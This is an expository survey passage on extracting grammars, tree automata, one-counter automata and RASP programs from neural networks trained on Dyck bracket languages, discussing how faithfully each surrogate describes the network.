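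Deeper nesting in Java code caused no noticeable gap. The researchers suggest that in code written by people, other features of the text often reveal the type of bracket, so the network depends less on finding the exact bracket it pairs with. Artificial bracket strings remove those clues, so they test more strictly whether a surrogate has captured the matching mechanism.

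## Extracting grammars and counter automata by queries

When L* learns from a perfect recogniser of Dyck-1, it produces finite automata for depth limits 1, 2, 3 and so on, and never finishes. The methods in this section look for one finite description that covers every depth. Such a description needs a stack or a counter, and the main difficulty is telling whether that stack or counter reflects the network or only the extraction method.

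Networks with a built-in stack did not have this difficulty. *The Neural Network Pushdown Automaton* (2017) describes a recurrent network connected to an external stack. Its extraction procedure produced a correct pushdown automaton for each training language, including balanced brackets.

### Reading a grammar from growing automata

A **context-free grammar** is a set of rules that each replace a single symbol with a string. Dyck-1 has a grammar with three rules, which replace `D` with nothing, `(D)`, or `DD`. The grammar generates `(())` by starting from `D`, applying the second rule twice to get `((D))`, and then replacing `D` with nothing.

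Yellin and Weiss (2021), in *Synthesizing Context-free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks*, ran L* on a recurrent network and kept every automaton that L* produced, not only the last. They looked for rules that turn each automaton into the next, and treated the sequence as evidence for a context-free grammar.

Their building blocks, called patterns, are small automata with one entry state and one exit state. For aⁿbⁿ, one basic pattern accepts `a` and the other accepts `b`. Joining them gives an automaton that accepts only `ab`. A growth rule then inserts another copy of this joined pattern at the state where the `a` part meets the `b` part, so the automaton also accepts `aabb`. Applying the rule again adds `aaabbb`, so one starting rule and one growth rule describe the whole infinite series.

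For Dyck-1 the pattern is a loop, in which an opening bracket leads from state 0 to state 1 and a closing bracket leads back. Inserting the same loop at state 1 gives the automaton for Dyck-(1,2), and inserting it again at the new state gives Dyck-(1,3). L* produces this same series. Dyck-2 has two loops, one for each bracket type, and each insertion adds one possible stack, which matches the slower progress of L* on that language.

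Automata from trained networks rarely grow this neatly, either because the network has not learned the language exactly or because of how L* builds its hypotheses. Yellin and Weiss therefore designed their algorithm to recover the rules even when some of the automata do not fit the pattern.

Yellin and Weiss wanted the grammar to extend the network's behaviour on shallow strings to unlimited depth, and they suggest using it to help the network classify strings that are too deep for it. The grammar is therefore a poor guide to how the network behaves at those depths. For example, a grammar based on the automata that Weiss and colleagues extracted up to depth 8 would correctly classify brackets nested 100 deep, but this would not be evidence that the network can classify them correctly.

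### Turning strings into trees

Barbot, Bollig and colleagues (2021) restricted the problem to visibly pushdown languages in *Extracting Context-Free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks using Tree-Automata Learning*. In a visibly pushdown automaton, the input symbol alone determines whether the automaton pushes onto its stack, pops from it or leaves it unchanged. Brackets fit this restriction because an opening bracket always pushes and a closing bracket always pops. Two of the researchers, Bollig and Khmelnitsky (2021), note in an online discussion that palindromes do not fit. In `abba`, for instance, the first `b` would have to push and the second pop.

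Under this restriction, anyone can pair up the opening and closing symbols of a string without consulting the network, and then write the string as a tree. Each opening symbol becomes a node with two branches. The left branch holds everything between the symbol and its partner. The right branch starts with the partner and continues with whatever follows the pair. A square marks an empty string. If `a` opens and `b` closes, the tree for `aabb` is:

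```
        a
      /   \
     a     b
    / \    |
   □   b   □
       |
       □
```

Reading each node before its branches, and left branches before right ones, gives back `aabb`.

A **tree automaton** works from the leaves up. It assigns each node a state that depends only on the node's label and the states of its branches. Two states are enough for Dyck-1, which we can call "balanced" and "closing":

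- An empty leaf is balanced.
- A `b` above a balanced branch is closing.
- An `a` with a balanced left branch and a closing right branch is balanced.

The automaton accepts a tree if its root is balanced. In the tree above, the inner `b` is closing, so the inner `a` is balanced. The outer `b` is also closing, so the root is balanced and the automaton accepts the tree. These two states work at any depth because the tree's shape already represents the nesting.

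A version of L* learns tree automata, using a table with a row for each tree and a column for each larger tree with a gap in it. To answer a membership query, the method turns the tree back into a string and runs the network on it. It then converts the finished tree automaton into a grammar. As a grammar, Dyck-1 needs two rules, which replace S with nothing or with (S)S. For equivalence queries, Barbot and colleagues combined random tests with a guided search through the recurrent network's hidden states.

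The user has to declare in advance which symbols push and which pop, even with methods that use no queries. *Passive Model Learning of Visibly Deterministic Context-free Grammars* (Muškardin and Burgstaller, 2025) describes a method that learns from a fixed list of labelled strings, and its example code names the opening bracket as a push symbol before learning begins. V-Star (2024) instead infers the nesting structure of program inputs such as JSON, but it also always returns a visibly pushdown grammar.

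### Testing a transformer with random trees

da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata Applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, adapted Barbot and colleagues' method to transformers. They replaced the search through hidden states, which works only for recurrent networks, with tests on random trees. The new method needs only the network's yes-or-no answers. It compares the hypothesis with those answers on each tree, uses the first disagreement as a counterexample, and stops when a whole sample produces none.

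The sample for the i-th equivalence query contains

n(i) = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

trees. Here ε is the share of trees on which a disagreement is tolerable, and δ is the acceptable risk of stopping with a worse hypothesis. If a hypothesis is wrong on more than a fraction ε of trees, the chance that n random trees all miss the error is less than e^(−εn). The formula makes this chance δ/2ⁱ, and these chances add up to at most δ over the whole run.

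For the transformer, da Silva and Yovine set both ε and δ to 0.05 because running the network on each string was slow. The first query then needs 20 × (2.996 + 0.693), or about 74 trees, and each later query needs about 14 more than the last. For their artificial targets, they set both to 0.005, which requires about 1,200 trees at the first query.

This guarantee applies to random trees, and very few of them encode a balanced string. The trees for the transformer had a maximum depth of 5. If that allows up to five branches between the root and a leaf, there are about 1.13 billion possible trees for Dyck-1, and only 22 encode a balanced string. A generator that picks each node's label at random would produce balanced strings more often than one that makes all trees equally likely, but only about 1.3% of its trees would encode a non-empty one, or about one in a sample of 74. The test therefore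 gives hardly any assurance about balanced strings, and none about strings nested more than four deep.

### A correct grammar from a network that fails

Unbalanced strings make up most of the sample, but Barbot and colleagues' method does not run the network on them. It automatically answers "no" for any tree that does not have the shape the encoding produces, a rule that da Silva and Yovine call a gate.

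The gate is harmless for some trees. If we swap the two branches of the inner `a` in the tree above, the new tree has the wrong shape but still spells `aabb`. The correct tree for `aabb` already records the network's answer, so a second record would be redundant. But if we replace the outer `b` branch with an empty leaf, the tree spells `aab`, which is unbalanced and has no correct tree. No other tree records the network's answer for `aab`, so the automatic "no" is only an assumption that the network rejects it.

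da Silva and Yovine tested this assumption in two ways. They added a detector to the gated learner, which runs the target on each unbalanced string and records whether it accepts, without telling the learner. They also built a hybrid learner that receives the target's real answers on unbalanced strings and keeps the automatic "no" only for duplicates like the swapped tree.

They tried both learners on 15 visibly pushdown languages, two artificial targets outside that class, and a bidirectional transformer (one with no causal mask) that Molinolo De Ferrari had trained to classify strings as in or out of Dyck-1. In the table, a probe is a query about a tree that spells an unbalanced string.

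| Target | Learner | Queries | Probes | Probes the target accepted | States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 visibly pushdown languages | either | 30,655 in total | 24,228 | 0 | 1 to 4 each |
| Accepts every string | gated | 1,117 | 684 | 684 | 2 |
| Accepts every string | hybrid | 45,051 | 33,478 | 33,478 | 21 |
| Dyck-1, with or without an extra `)` in front | gated | 1,209 | 708 | 134 | 2 |
| Dyck-1, with or without an extra `)` in front | hybrid | 13,491 | 8,576 | 1,777 | 12 |
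| Transformer trained on Dyck-1 | gated | 136 | 78 | 33 | 2 |
| Transformer trained on Dyck-1 | hybrid | 13,594 | 12,001 | 9,535 | 53 |

After 136 queries, the gated learner returned exactly the two-rule grammar for Dyck-1. But the transformer had accepted 33 of the 78 unbalanced probes, so it does not recognise Dyck-1, and the grammar does not describe it accurately. The grammar's fidelity to the transformer is at most 76% on these 136 queries and at most 30% on the hybrid learner's queries.

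The target that accepts every string shows that the gated result is weak evidence about a network. That target had an extra symbol besides the two brackets. With only the brackets, the gated learner would have extracted the same two-rule grammar from it, because the target would accept every balanced string and the gate would reject every unbalanced one. Dyck-1 contains all the balanced strings over its alphabet, so gated extraction can test only whether a network accepts balanced strings. Rejecting an extra bracket requires a counter or stack, and the gate does all of that rejecting. Even the test of balanced strings was small here, since at most 58 of the 136 queries could have used the network's answer.

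Dyck-2 would be a more informative target because the gate checks that opening and closing brackets pair up, but not that their types match. The string `([)]` would pass the gate, so the network would have to reject it. Gated extraction could then show whether a network matches bracket types, though it still could not show whether the network detects an extra bracket.

The hybrid learner gives a much better picture of the transformer's errors. Of the 9,535 accepted probes, 5,071 had too many opening brackets and 4,464 had too many closing ones. By contrast, every accepted probe had too many closing brackets on the artificial target that allows an extra `)` in front. The detector can therefore help identify the kind of mistake a network makes.

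These counts do not give the transformer's error rate, because the hybrid learner chooses its queries partly in response to earlier answers rather than sampling unbalanced strings at random. Several trees can also yield the same string, so there may be fewer than 9,535 distinct errors. Da Silva and Yovine point out that a single accepted unbalanced string proves the target is not visibly pushdown with the declared brackets, whereas finding none is weaker evidence that it is.

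Accounting for the errors also makes the surrogate much harder to read. The hybrid learner's tree automaton has 53 states, and converting it to a grammar gives 259 rules, most of them duplicates or unreachable. The conversion uses only the parts of the automaton that build correctly shaped trees, so the grammar again describes Dyck-1 on the strings tested. The errors appear only in the tree automaton and in the list of accepted probes.

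The evidence comes from one usable network. Da Silva and Yovine also tried a version with a causal mask, but it rejected every non-empty string in their sample, and both learners returned a one-state automaton. The experiment shows that the gate can hide a serious failure, but it doesn't show how well the hybrid learner would describe a transformer that had learned Dyck-1 almost perfectly.

### Learning an automaton with one counter

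Since Dyck-1 needs only a counter, a one-counter automaton would be a simpler surrogate than a grammar. Mathew, Penelle and Sreejith (2024), in *Learning Real-Time One-Counter Automata Using Polynomially Many Queries*, developed an algorithm that learns such machines. The counter can't go below zero and changes by at most 1 per symbol. A machine accepts if it ends in an accepting state, whatever the counter's value. Besides membership queries, the learner can make two kinds of query:

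- A **counter value query** asks what value the teacher's counter has after a string.
- An equivalence query asks whether a hypothesis always gives the same answer and the same counter value as the teacher's machine. If not, the teacher returns a shortest string on which they differ.

Dyck-1 requires a small adjustment in this setting. The machine tests its counter before each step, so if the counter held the depth, the machine could not tell whether a closing bracket had just brought the depth to zero. It can avoid this problem by counting only the open brackets beyond the first:

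| State | Counter | On `(` | On `)` |
|---|---|---|---|
| closed (accepting) | 0 | go to open, counter unchanged | go to rejected, counter unchanged |
| open | 0 | stay, add 1 | go to closed, counter unchanged |
| open | above 0 | stay, add 1 | stay, subtract 1 |
| rejected | 0 | stay, counter unchanged | stay, counter unchanged |

On `(())` the counter runs 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, and the machine ends in the closed state and accepts.

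Suppose this machine is the teacher. The learner's first table includes these rows:

| String | Accepted | Counter | Change on a further `(` | Change on a further `)` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `(` | no | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| `)` | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `((` | no | 1 | +1 | −1 |

The machine rejects both `(` and `)`, and its counter is 0 after each, but adding an opening bracket raises the counter after `(` but not after `)`. The two strings must therefore lead to different states, which makes three states including the accepting one.

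The learner passes the table to a SAT solver, a general program for solving logical constraints, which finds the smallest automaton consistent with it. The table contains little information about which states the machine enters when its counter is above zero, so the solver can fill in those transitions arbitrarily. If it sends the machine to the rejected state when a closing bracket arrives with the counter at 1, the hypothesis wrongly rejects `(())`, which the teacher can return as a counterexample.

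The learner adds `(())` and all its prefixes to the table. The new rows show that `(()` behaves exactly like `(`, so a closing bracket at counter value 1 must lead back to the open state. The solver can now produce the correct machine. If its machine is still wrong on deeper strings, another counterexample corrects it. The run then ends with three states, whereas L* does not terminate on this language.

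Mathew and colleagues prove that, for a teacher with n states, the algorithm needs at most n⁵ + 1 equivalence queries, the same number of solver calls, and a polynomial number of other queries. For three states, the bound is 244 equivalence queries, but on 400 random three-state machines the algorithm averaged 1.68 and never made more than four.

The solver takes nearly all the running time and limits the size of the machines the algorithm can learn. With five minutes for each machine, the algorithm learned all 400 random machines with ten states, 113 of 400 with thirteen states, and 4 of 400 with fifteen. Mathew and colleagues point out that finding the smallest machine is computationally hard even when the input symbols determine every counter change.

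For machines of that restricted kind, the learner can compute the counter value from the string, so it needs no counter value queries. The number of equivalence queries also falls to the order of n³. The Dyck-1 machine above is not of this kind, since its first opening bracket leaves the counter unchanged. An end marker would solve the problem, because the counter could then hold the depth and the machine could test it on reading the marker. But this version of the algorithm ignores every string that would take the counter below zero, so, like the gate, it would never query whether a network accepts `())(`.

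### Learning without counter values

*Learning Deterministic One-Counter Automata in Polynomial Time* (2025), by the same three researchers, removes the need for counter value queries. Its algorithm, OL*, uses only membership queries and equivalence queries that return a shortest counterexample. Previous algorithms for this problem could take exponential time.

OL* first uses L* to learn a finite automaton that is correct on all strings up to some length. For Dyck-1, this automaton is a chain of states for depths 0, 1, 2 and so on. OL* then looks for a substring that it can repeat to reach evenly spaced states. In this chain, each repeated opening bracket moves the automaton forward one state.

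OL* gives all the states in such a sequence the same colour. The colour becomes one state of the counter automaton, and a state's position in the sequence becomes the counter value. An opening bracket moves each state one place forward, so it becomes "add 1", and a closing bracket becomes "subtract 1". States at the start of the sequence, where the automaton must test for zero, remain separate. As in Yellin and Weiss's method, a repeating structure in a large finite automaton becomes a rule that works at any depth.

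The algorithm runs in polynomial time, but the polynomials are enormous. For a three-state target, the proof's bounds require the first finite automaton to be correct on all strings of up to at least 10³³ symbols. The researchers acknowledge that the algorithm is impractical as it stands and say they meant only to prove that polynomial time is possible.

### Obstacles to using counter learning on transformers

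Nobody appears to have applied either of these algorithms to a transformer. The 2024 algorithm is fast enough for small machines, but it needs counter values, which a transformer does not output. An experimenter could estimate them with a depth probe, but the algorithm would treat the probe's errors as correct values. The experimenter could instead calculate the exact depth from the string, but then the extracted machine would contain a depth counter whether or not the network did, because the experimenter would have supplied it, just as the declared brackets and the gate supplied the stack.

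Equivalence queries are also difficult, because both algorithms require a shortest counterexample. Confirming that no shorter counterexample exists means testing every shorter string. There are about 2.1 million strings of up to 20 round brackets, few enough to test on a small transformer, but about 2.1 billion strings of up to 30.

Even with perfect answers to these queries, the guarantees hold only if some one-counter automaton matches the target exactly, and trained transformers often give answers that no small one can match. A network that averages brackets may accept a long string with one unclosed bracket but reject a short one, so its answer depends on length as well as depth, which a counter that tracks only depth cannot reproduce. Less regular mistakes could each require extra states, and the 2024 algorithm already works poorly with more than about a dozen states.

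One-counter extraction cannot recover Shuffle-2, even from a perfect network, because the language needs two counters. The grammar methods cannot recover it either, since Shuffle-2 has no context-free grammar. It includes, for example, strings with m round opening brackets, n square opening brackets, m round closing brackets and n square closing brackets, in that order. A single stack cannot check both pairs of numbers, because the square brackets are on top of the round ones when the round closing brackets arrive.

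A more realistic aim for Dyck-1 would be the smallest one-counter automaton that agrees with a network on every string, balanced or unbalanced, up to a stated length, such as 20 symbols. Mathew and colleagues note that equivalence queries with a length limit can replace those that return a shortest counterexample. The automaton might not match the network on longer strings. The missing counter values would still be a problem unless the solver could determine them along with the states.

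## Translating trained weights into counting programs

Methods that learn from queries use only a network's answers, so a counter or stack in the result may come from the method instead of the network. Decompilation starts from the weights. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, which Xinting Huang, Aleksandra Bakalova and three colleagues presented at ICML in 2026, describes how to rewrite a trained transformer as a program and then remove the parts the network doesn't need. The results include short counting programs for three depth-limited bracket languages.

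### The language D-RASP

The programs are in D-RASP, short for "decompiled RASP", a dialect of the RASP language that uses softmax attention. Every program starts with two variables. At each position, `token` is a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the current token, and `pos` marks the position in the same way. The language has four main operations:

- `select` gives a score to each pair of positions. It takes a query variable, a key variable and a table of numbers. If both variables are `token`, the score is the table's entry for the current token and the earlier token. A shorter form uses only the earlier token.
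- `aggregate` turns scores into attention weights with softmax and averages a variable over all positions so far. Without any scores, it takes a plain average.
- `element_wise_op` applies a function at each position separately, like the feed-forward part of a transformer.
- `project` multiplies a variable by a matrix to give every possible next token a score.

The program adds up the scores from all its `project` lines. For formal languages, a token counts as legal if its total is positive.

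### Rewriting the network exactly

The vector that enters the first layer is a token vector plus a position vector. An attention score multiplies two such sums, so it splits into four terms: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each term becomes one `select` line. The token-with-token table has one row and one column per token, even if the network's vectors have 256 numbers. The tables are readable because their entries refer to brackets rather than hidden-state coordinates.

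Later layers work the same way, but every route information can take through the network becomes a separate variable. With four heads per layer, each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, and each head needs a `select` line for every pair of variables. A one-layer network with four heads becomes a program of 56 lines, and a four-layer one becomes 16,201,616 lines.

Layer normalisation would prevent this splitting, because it divides each vector by its own standard deviation, which changes from position to position. The method replaces that varying divisor with a fixed number for each normalisation step. The researchers prove that the D-RASP program computes exactly the same function as the network if this replacement does not change the network's behaviour, a condition they call the **linear layer norm assumption**.

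For bracket languages, the assumption rules out some plausible solutions. A trained network that relied on layer normalisation to encode depth, as Yao and colleagues' construction does, would no longer work after the replacement.

### Pruning and simplifying

The researchers avoid writing out the 16 million lines by pruning the network. They first remove connections between whole components, such as heads, then individual routes, and finally individual query-key products. Each connection has a trainable gate. Closing the gate replaces the signal with a constant vector, so the connection carries no information about the string. Training adjusts the gates and constants together, with a penalty for each open gate and another for any difference between the pruned network's output probabilities and the original's.

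A larger penalty on open gates gives a shorter program that matches the network less closely. The researchers try many penalties and keep the shortest program that agrees with the original network on at least 90% of strings. For formal languages, a string counts as agreement only if the program and the network classify every token the same way at every position. This standard is demanding because, on strings of 75 symbols, 90% agreement allows only about one disagreement in 700 positions if the disagreements are independent.

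The remaining tables and functions may still be hard to read, so the method tries to replace them with simple ones from a library. The library includes, for example, a table that selects the previous position and a function that keeps only the largest entry of a vector. This worked for 34% of the `select` operations, 30% of the `project` operations and 19% of the feed-forward functions. The method pushes the values in the other tables towards zeros and whole numbers. The researchers interpret the other feed-forward functions by looking at their outputs on sample inputs.

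Simplification can lower agreement again. Two of the published programs, neither for a bracket language, ended at 80% and 86% agreement, below the threshold their pruned versions had passed.

### The program for Dyck-(1,2)

For Dyck-(1,2), which the researchers call Dyck-2, the network had one layer, one head and vectors of 16 numbers. It trained on strings of up to 50 symbols and got every test string of up to 150 right. The extracted program's accuracy and its agreement with the network were both 1.00. It has nine lines, which condense to four:

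```
scores = select(query: token, key: token, table A)
shares = aggregate(scores, token)
rule   = element_wise_op(shares)
output = project(rule) + project(shares) + project(token) + constant
```

The `shares` variable holds the fractions of attention on the start token, opening brackets and closing brackets. Table A gives opening and closing brackets unequal weights, so these fractions are not simple frequencies, but the program can still recover the depth from them.

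Suppose an opening bracket gets twice as much weight as a closing bracket or the start token. These weights are invented, and the learned ones may also depend on the current token. After p opening and c closing brackets, the total weight is 1 + 2p + c, and the start token's share of it is 1/(1 + 2p + c). Subtracting the closing brackets' share from half the opening brackets' share gives (p − c)/(1 + 2p + c). Dividing this difference by the start token's share gives the depth, p − c.

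| Read so far | Start share | Opening share | Closing share | Half of opening minus closing | Legal next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | `(` or end |
| `(` | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | `(` or `)` |
| `((` | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | 2/5 | `)` |
| `(()` | 1/6 | 4/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | `(` or `)` |
| `(())` | 1/7 | 4/7 | 2/7 | 0 | `(` or end |

An opening bracket is legal if the number in the fifth column is less than twice the start share, a closing bracket is legal if the number is positive, and the end marker is legal if it is zero. At the end of `(())`, opening brackets have twice the share of closing brackets, but the factor of one half corrects for this.

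The correction has to be accurate because its error adds up with each finished pair. If the program multiplied the opening share by 0.52 instead of 0.5, each finished pair would leave a remainder of 0.04 start shares. After 13 pairs the total would exceed half a start share, and the program, with its cut-off halfway between depths 0 and 1, would classify the balanced string as unfinished. To classify a balanced string of 75 pairs correctly, the program must keep the remainder per pair below 1/150 of a start share.

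The researchers connect the unequal weights with Wen and colleagues' work on unbalanced attention, and note that imbalance may cause errors on longer strings. But unequal weights alone do not violate Wen and colleagues' balance condition, because later parts of the network can compensate, and in the example above finished pairs cancel exactly.

The three-state automaton for Dyck-(1,2) would also agree with this network on every valid string the researchers tested, but the two surrogates predict different behaviour on untested strings. The counting program has to detect smaller differences as the string grows, while the automaton works equally well at every length.

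They also differ on invalid strings. After `((()))`, the counting rule in the example accepts the end of the string, while an automaton with a reject state does not. The researchers used only valid strings, so the reported agreement gives no information about this difference.

### The link to C-RASP

A theorem in the paper identifies a part of D-RASP with C-RASP, the counting language used to predict which tasks transformers generalise on. It covers D-RASP programs that meet three conditions:

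- The program does not use `pos`.
- Every number in its `select` and `project` tables is either minus infinity or the logarithm of a positive rational number.
- The results of `aggregate` and `element_wise_op` are whole multiples of a fixed small step, with anything in between rounded down.

These programs define exactly the same functions as C-RASP programs.

The condition on logarithms ensures that the ratios between nonzero attention weights are rational. A token with a score of ln 2, as in the example above, gets twice the weight of a token with a score of 0, and a token with a score of minus infinity gets no weight. Comparing weighted averages then amounts to comparing whole-number multiples of counts, which C-RASP can do.

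In the other direction, a C-RASP comparison such as "at least as many opening as closing brackets" becomes a plain average of +1s and −1s, followed by a test of whether the average is at least zero. The test is reliable only if the average is rounded down. On a long string with one closing bracket too many, the average is slightly negative, and rounding down keeps it negative. Rounding to the nearest step would turn it into zero once the string was long enough, and the test would wrongly succeed.

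The theorem shows that the recovered bracket programs belong to a family closely related to C-RASP, at least when they don't use `pos`, as is the case for Dyck-(1,2) and Dyck-(1,4). It doesn't show that they are C-RASP programs, because trained weights are not exact logarithms of rational numbers.

### Deeper limits

The shortest bracket program came from a network with one layer and two heads, trained on Dyck-(1,4). Pruning removed one head and left the other with uniform attention, so the program has only four lines: average the tokens, apply a function, project, and output. The researchers examined the function on eleven sample inputs and found that it determines which tokens are legal by comparing counts. An opening bracket is legal if the number of opening brackets minus closing brackets is less than four times the number of start tokens, which is always one. A closing bracket is legal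 if there are more opening than closing brackets, and the end marker is legal if the numbers are equal.

As in the Dyck-(1,2) example, the start token's share serves as the unit of depth. This unit distinguishes `()(` from `()()((`, which have the same ratio of depth to length. The opening brackets' share minus the closing brackets' share is 1/4 for the first string, or one start share, and 2/7 for the second, or two start shares.

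A person wrote the rule by interpreting the learned function, which the extracted program still contains. The program agreed with the network on 99% of strings, but that figure does not test the written rule, which is the definition of Dyck-(1,4). The network kept working after the researchers removed every source of information except a plain average of its tokens, which is better evidence that it counts.

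The Dyck-(1,12) network had four layers with two heads each. By the researchers' formula, its full translation has 389,096 lines. The pruned program has 14, and all its operations come from the first layer, so it meets the agreement threshold without the other three.

This program is less tidy, with two heads that feed separate functions. One head averages the tokens uniformly, and the other gives extra weight to the start token. The two functions correct each other's errors. After a single opening bracket, for instance, one function wrongly lowers the score for another opening bracket, and the other raises it by more. Averages of `pos` act mainly as a constant that keeps special tokens out of the predictions. The researchers explain how the program checks balance but do not identify the part that enforces the limit of 12.

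Simplifying the Dyck-(1,12) program raised its accuracy from 92% to 100% and its agreement with the network from 92% to 99%. One likely reason is that this stage trains the remaining tables on the original task and uses agreement with the network only to decide when to stop. Some of the final program's accuracy may therefore come from this training rather than from the network. The network's accuracy, averaged over the three length ranges in the table below, is 99.1%, so a perfect program would agree with it about 99% of the time without reproducing any of its mistakes.

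### Which networks decompiled

The researchers trained networks on 17 regular languages and 11 other tasks, such as sorting and copying. For each task, they tried up to 108 combinations of network size and training settings and kept the network that did best on longer inputs. The table shows the bracket and counting tasks.

| Task | Layers, heads | Up to 50 symbols | 51 to 100 | 101 to 150 | Program |
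|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-(1,2) | 1, 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 9 lines |
| Dyck-(1,3) | 1, 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | none |
| Dyck-(1,4) | 1, 2 | 100% | 100% | 98.3% | 4 lines |
| Dyck-(1,12) | 4, 2 | 100% | 100% | 97.4% | 14 lines |
| Even number of a's | 1, 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5 lines |
| Number of a's divisible by 4 | 2, 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | none |
| Majority: more 0s or more 1s | 1, 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 3 lines |
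| Parity: even or odd number of 1s | 4, 4 | 93.9% | 67.5% | 63.2% | none |

These scores are much better than those of Bhattamishra and colleagues' transformers from 2020, which did badly on longer strings from depth-limited languages. The start token is a likely reason, since the recovered programs use it to measure depth. Another likely reason is that the new training placed each string at a random offset, so the network learned every position vector it would later need. The results do not contradict the October 2026 tests, in which networks failed on depth-limited languages, because those tests went up to eight times the training length and these only up to three. The Dyck-(1,4) network's accuracy was already falling at 101 to 150 symbols.

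Some of the counting programs contain no counter. The program that checks for an even number of a's retrieves the start token's position and compares it with the current one, using a learned function of the two positions. In another task, the network has to count up from one number to another. Its program looks up each next number in a table that maps 14 to 15, 15 to 16, and so on.

The majority task, deciding which of two symbols is more common in a string, requires unbounded counting because no finite automaton can do it for strings of every length. The three-line program extracted for this task averages the tokens and uses the averages as scores for the answer. When the task used 26 letters, a one-layer network and a four-layer network yielded equivalent three-line programs, although the full translation of the four-layer network has 16 million lines.

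### Decompilation and longer inputs

The researchers counted a network as generalising if it scored at least 90% on inputs of 101 to 150 symbols. Of the 11 tasks that were not formal languages, eight had a generalising network, and all eight gave programs. Of the 17 regular languages, 14 had a generalising network, and nine of those 14 gave programs. In each group, the three without a generalising network gave none.

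*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* reports results for ten networks, trained from different random starting points, on each of eight tasks. On one task, solving three interleaved majority problems, none of the ten generalised to longer inputs, but two yielded programs. These two are exceptions to Bakalova's claim, in a June 2026 post about the paper, that models that do not generalise in this way "cannot be decompiled". On another task, copying strings with no repeated pair of neighbouring symbols, all ten generalised but only seven yielded programs. None of the eight tasks was a bracket language, so each bracket program comes from a single network.

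Part of the link comes from how the researchers measure agreement. The tests use inputs of up to 150 symbols, so a program for a network that fails beyond 50 must reproduce its failures as well as its correct answers. To check this, they took six networks that were nearly perfect up to 50 symbols but did badly at 101 to 150, and tried to match them only on the short inputs. Three no longer needed ordinary layer normalisation, but agreement for the other three stayed near zero. Some networks therefore seem to use complicated methods even where they give the right answers. The programs for short inputs also do not match the networks on long ones, so they would not explain why the networks fail there.

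### What a failed decompilation means

The method can fail even when a simple program exists, as it did for the Dyck-(1,3) network. This network had perfect accuracy at every length tested, and the method found programs for the languages with limits of 2 and 4. Replacing 4 with 3 in the Dyck-(1,4) rule would give a short program that agrees with the network on essentially every test string, which passes the 90% threshold. The method did not find this program because the network stopped working when its layer normalisation was made linear.

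This result has at least two explanations. The network might count the same way as the others but use layer normalisation to magnify small differences on long strings, or it might track depth in some other way. Changing the shares of attention on opening and closing brackets while keeping ordinary layer normalisation in place could help distinguish the two explanations.

According to the slides for *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, networks that generalise meet the layer norm assumption in practice. But all five generalising networks that gave no program for their regular language failed because of this assumption, so exceptions are fairly common on these tasks. One of the five was trained on a language that, according to theory, C-RASP cannot express, so its failure is consistent with the theory. The researchers acknowledge that the method can miss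 a short algorithm. The method also requires most connections to be removable, but most of the failed networks still needed many connections when the researchers pruned them with ordinary layer normalisation.

### How far the programs reach

The networks resemble small versions of GPT-2, with at most four layers, four heads and vectors of 256 numbers. They use absolute position vectors, whereas many current language models use rotary encodings. The theory of generalisation to longer inputs is most developed for absolute position vectors. The networks have no vectors for positions beyond their context size, so they cannot process longer strings. The Dyck-(1,2) and Dyck-(1,4) programs do not use positions and can run on strings of any length, but they can be compared with the networks only up to the context size.

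In *Decompiling Transformers*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues doubt that a whole language model would reduce to a short program, though it may contain short programs for particular tasks. They leave this to future work. Their companion web page lets readers compare longer and shorter versions of each program and inspect the tables behind each line.

The study's bracket languages have a single bracket type and a depth limit, so its tasks include neither unlimited Dyck-1 nor any language that requires matching bracket types. D-RASP can express the kind of lookup that bracket matching needs. For example, the program for copying a string without repeated symbols finds the position just after the current symbol's earlier occurrence. Sharma and colleagues' two-layer networks for Dyck-(20,10) are small enough for the method. Decompiling one could show how its second layer finds the stack top, if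 the network does not depend on layer normalisation to compare depths.
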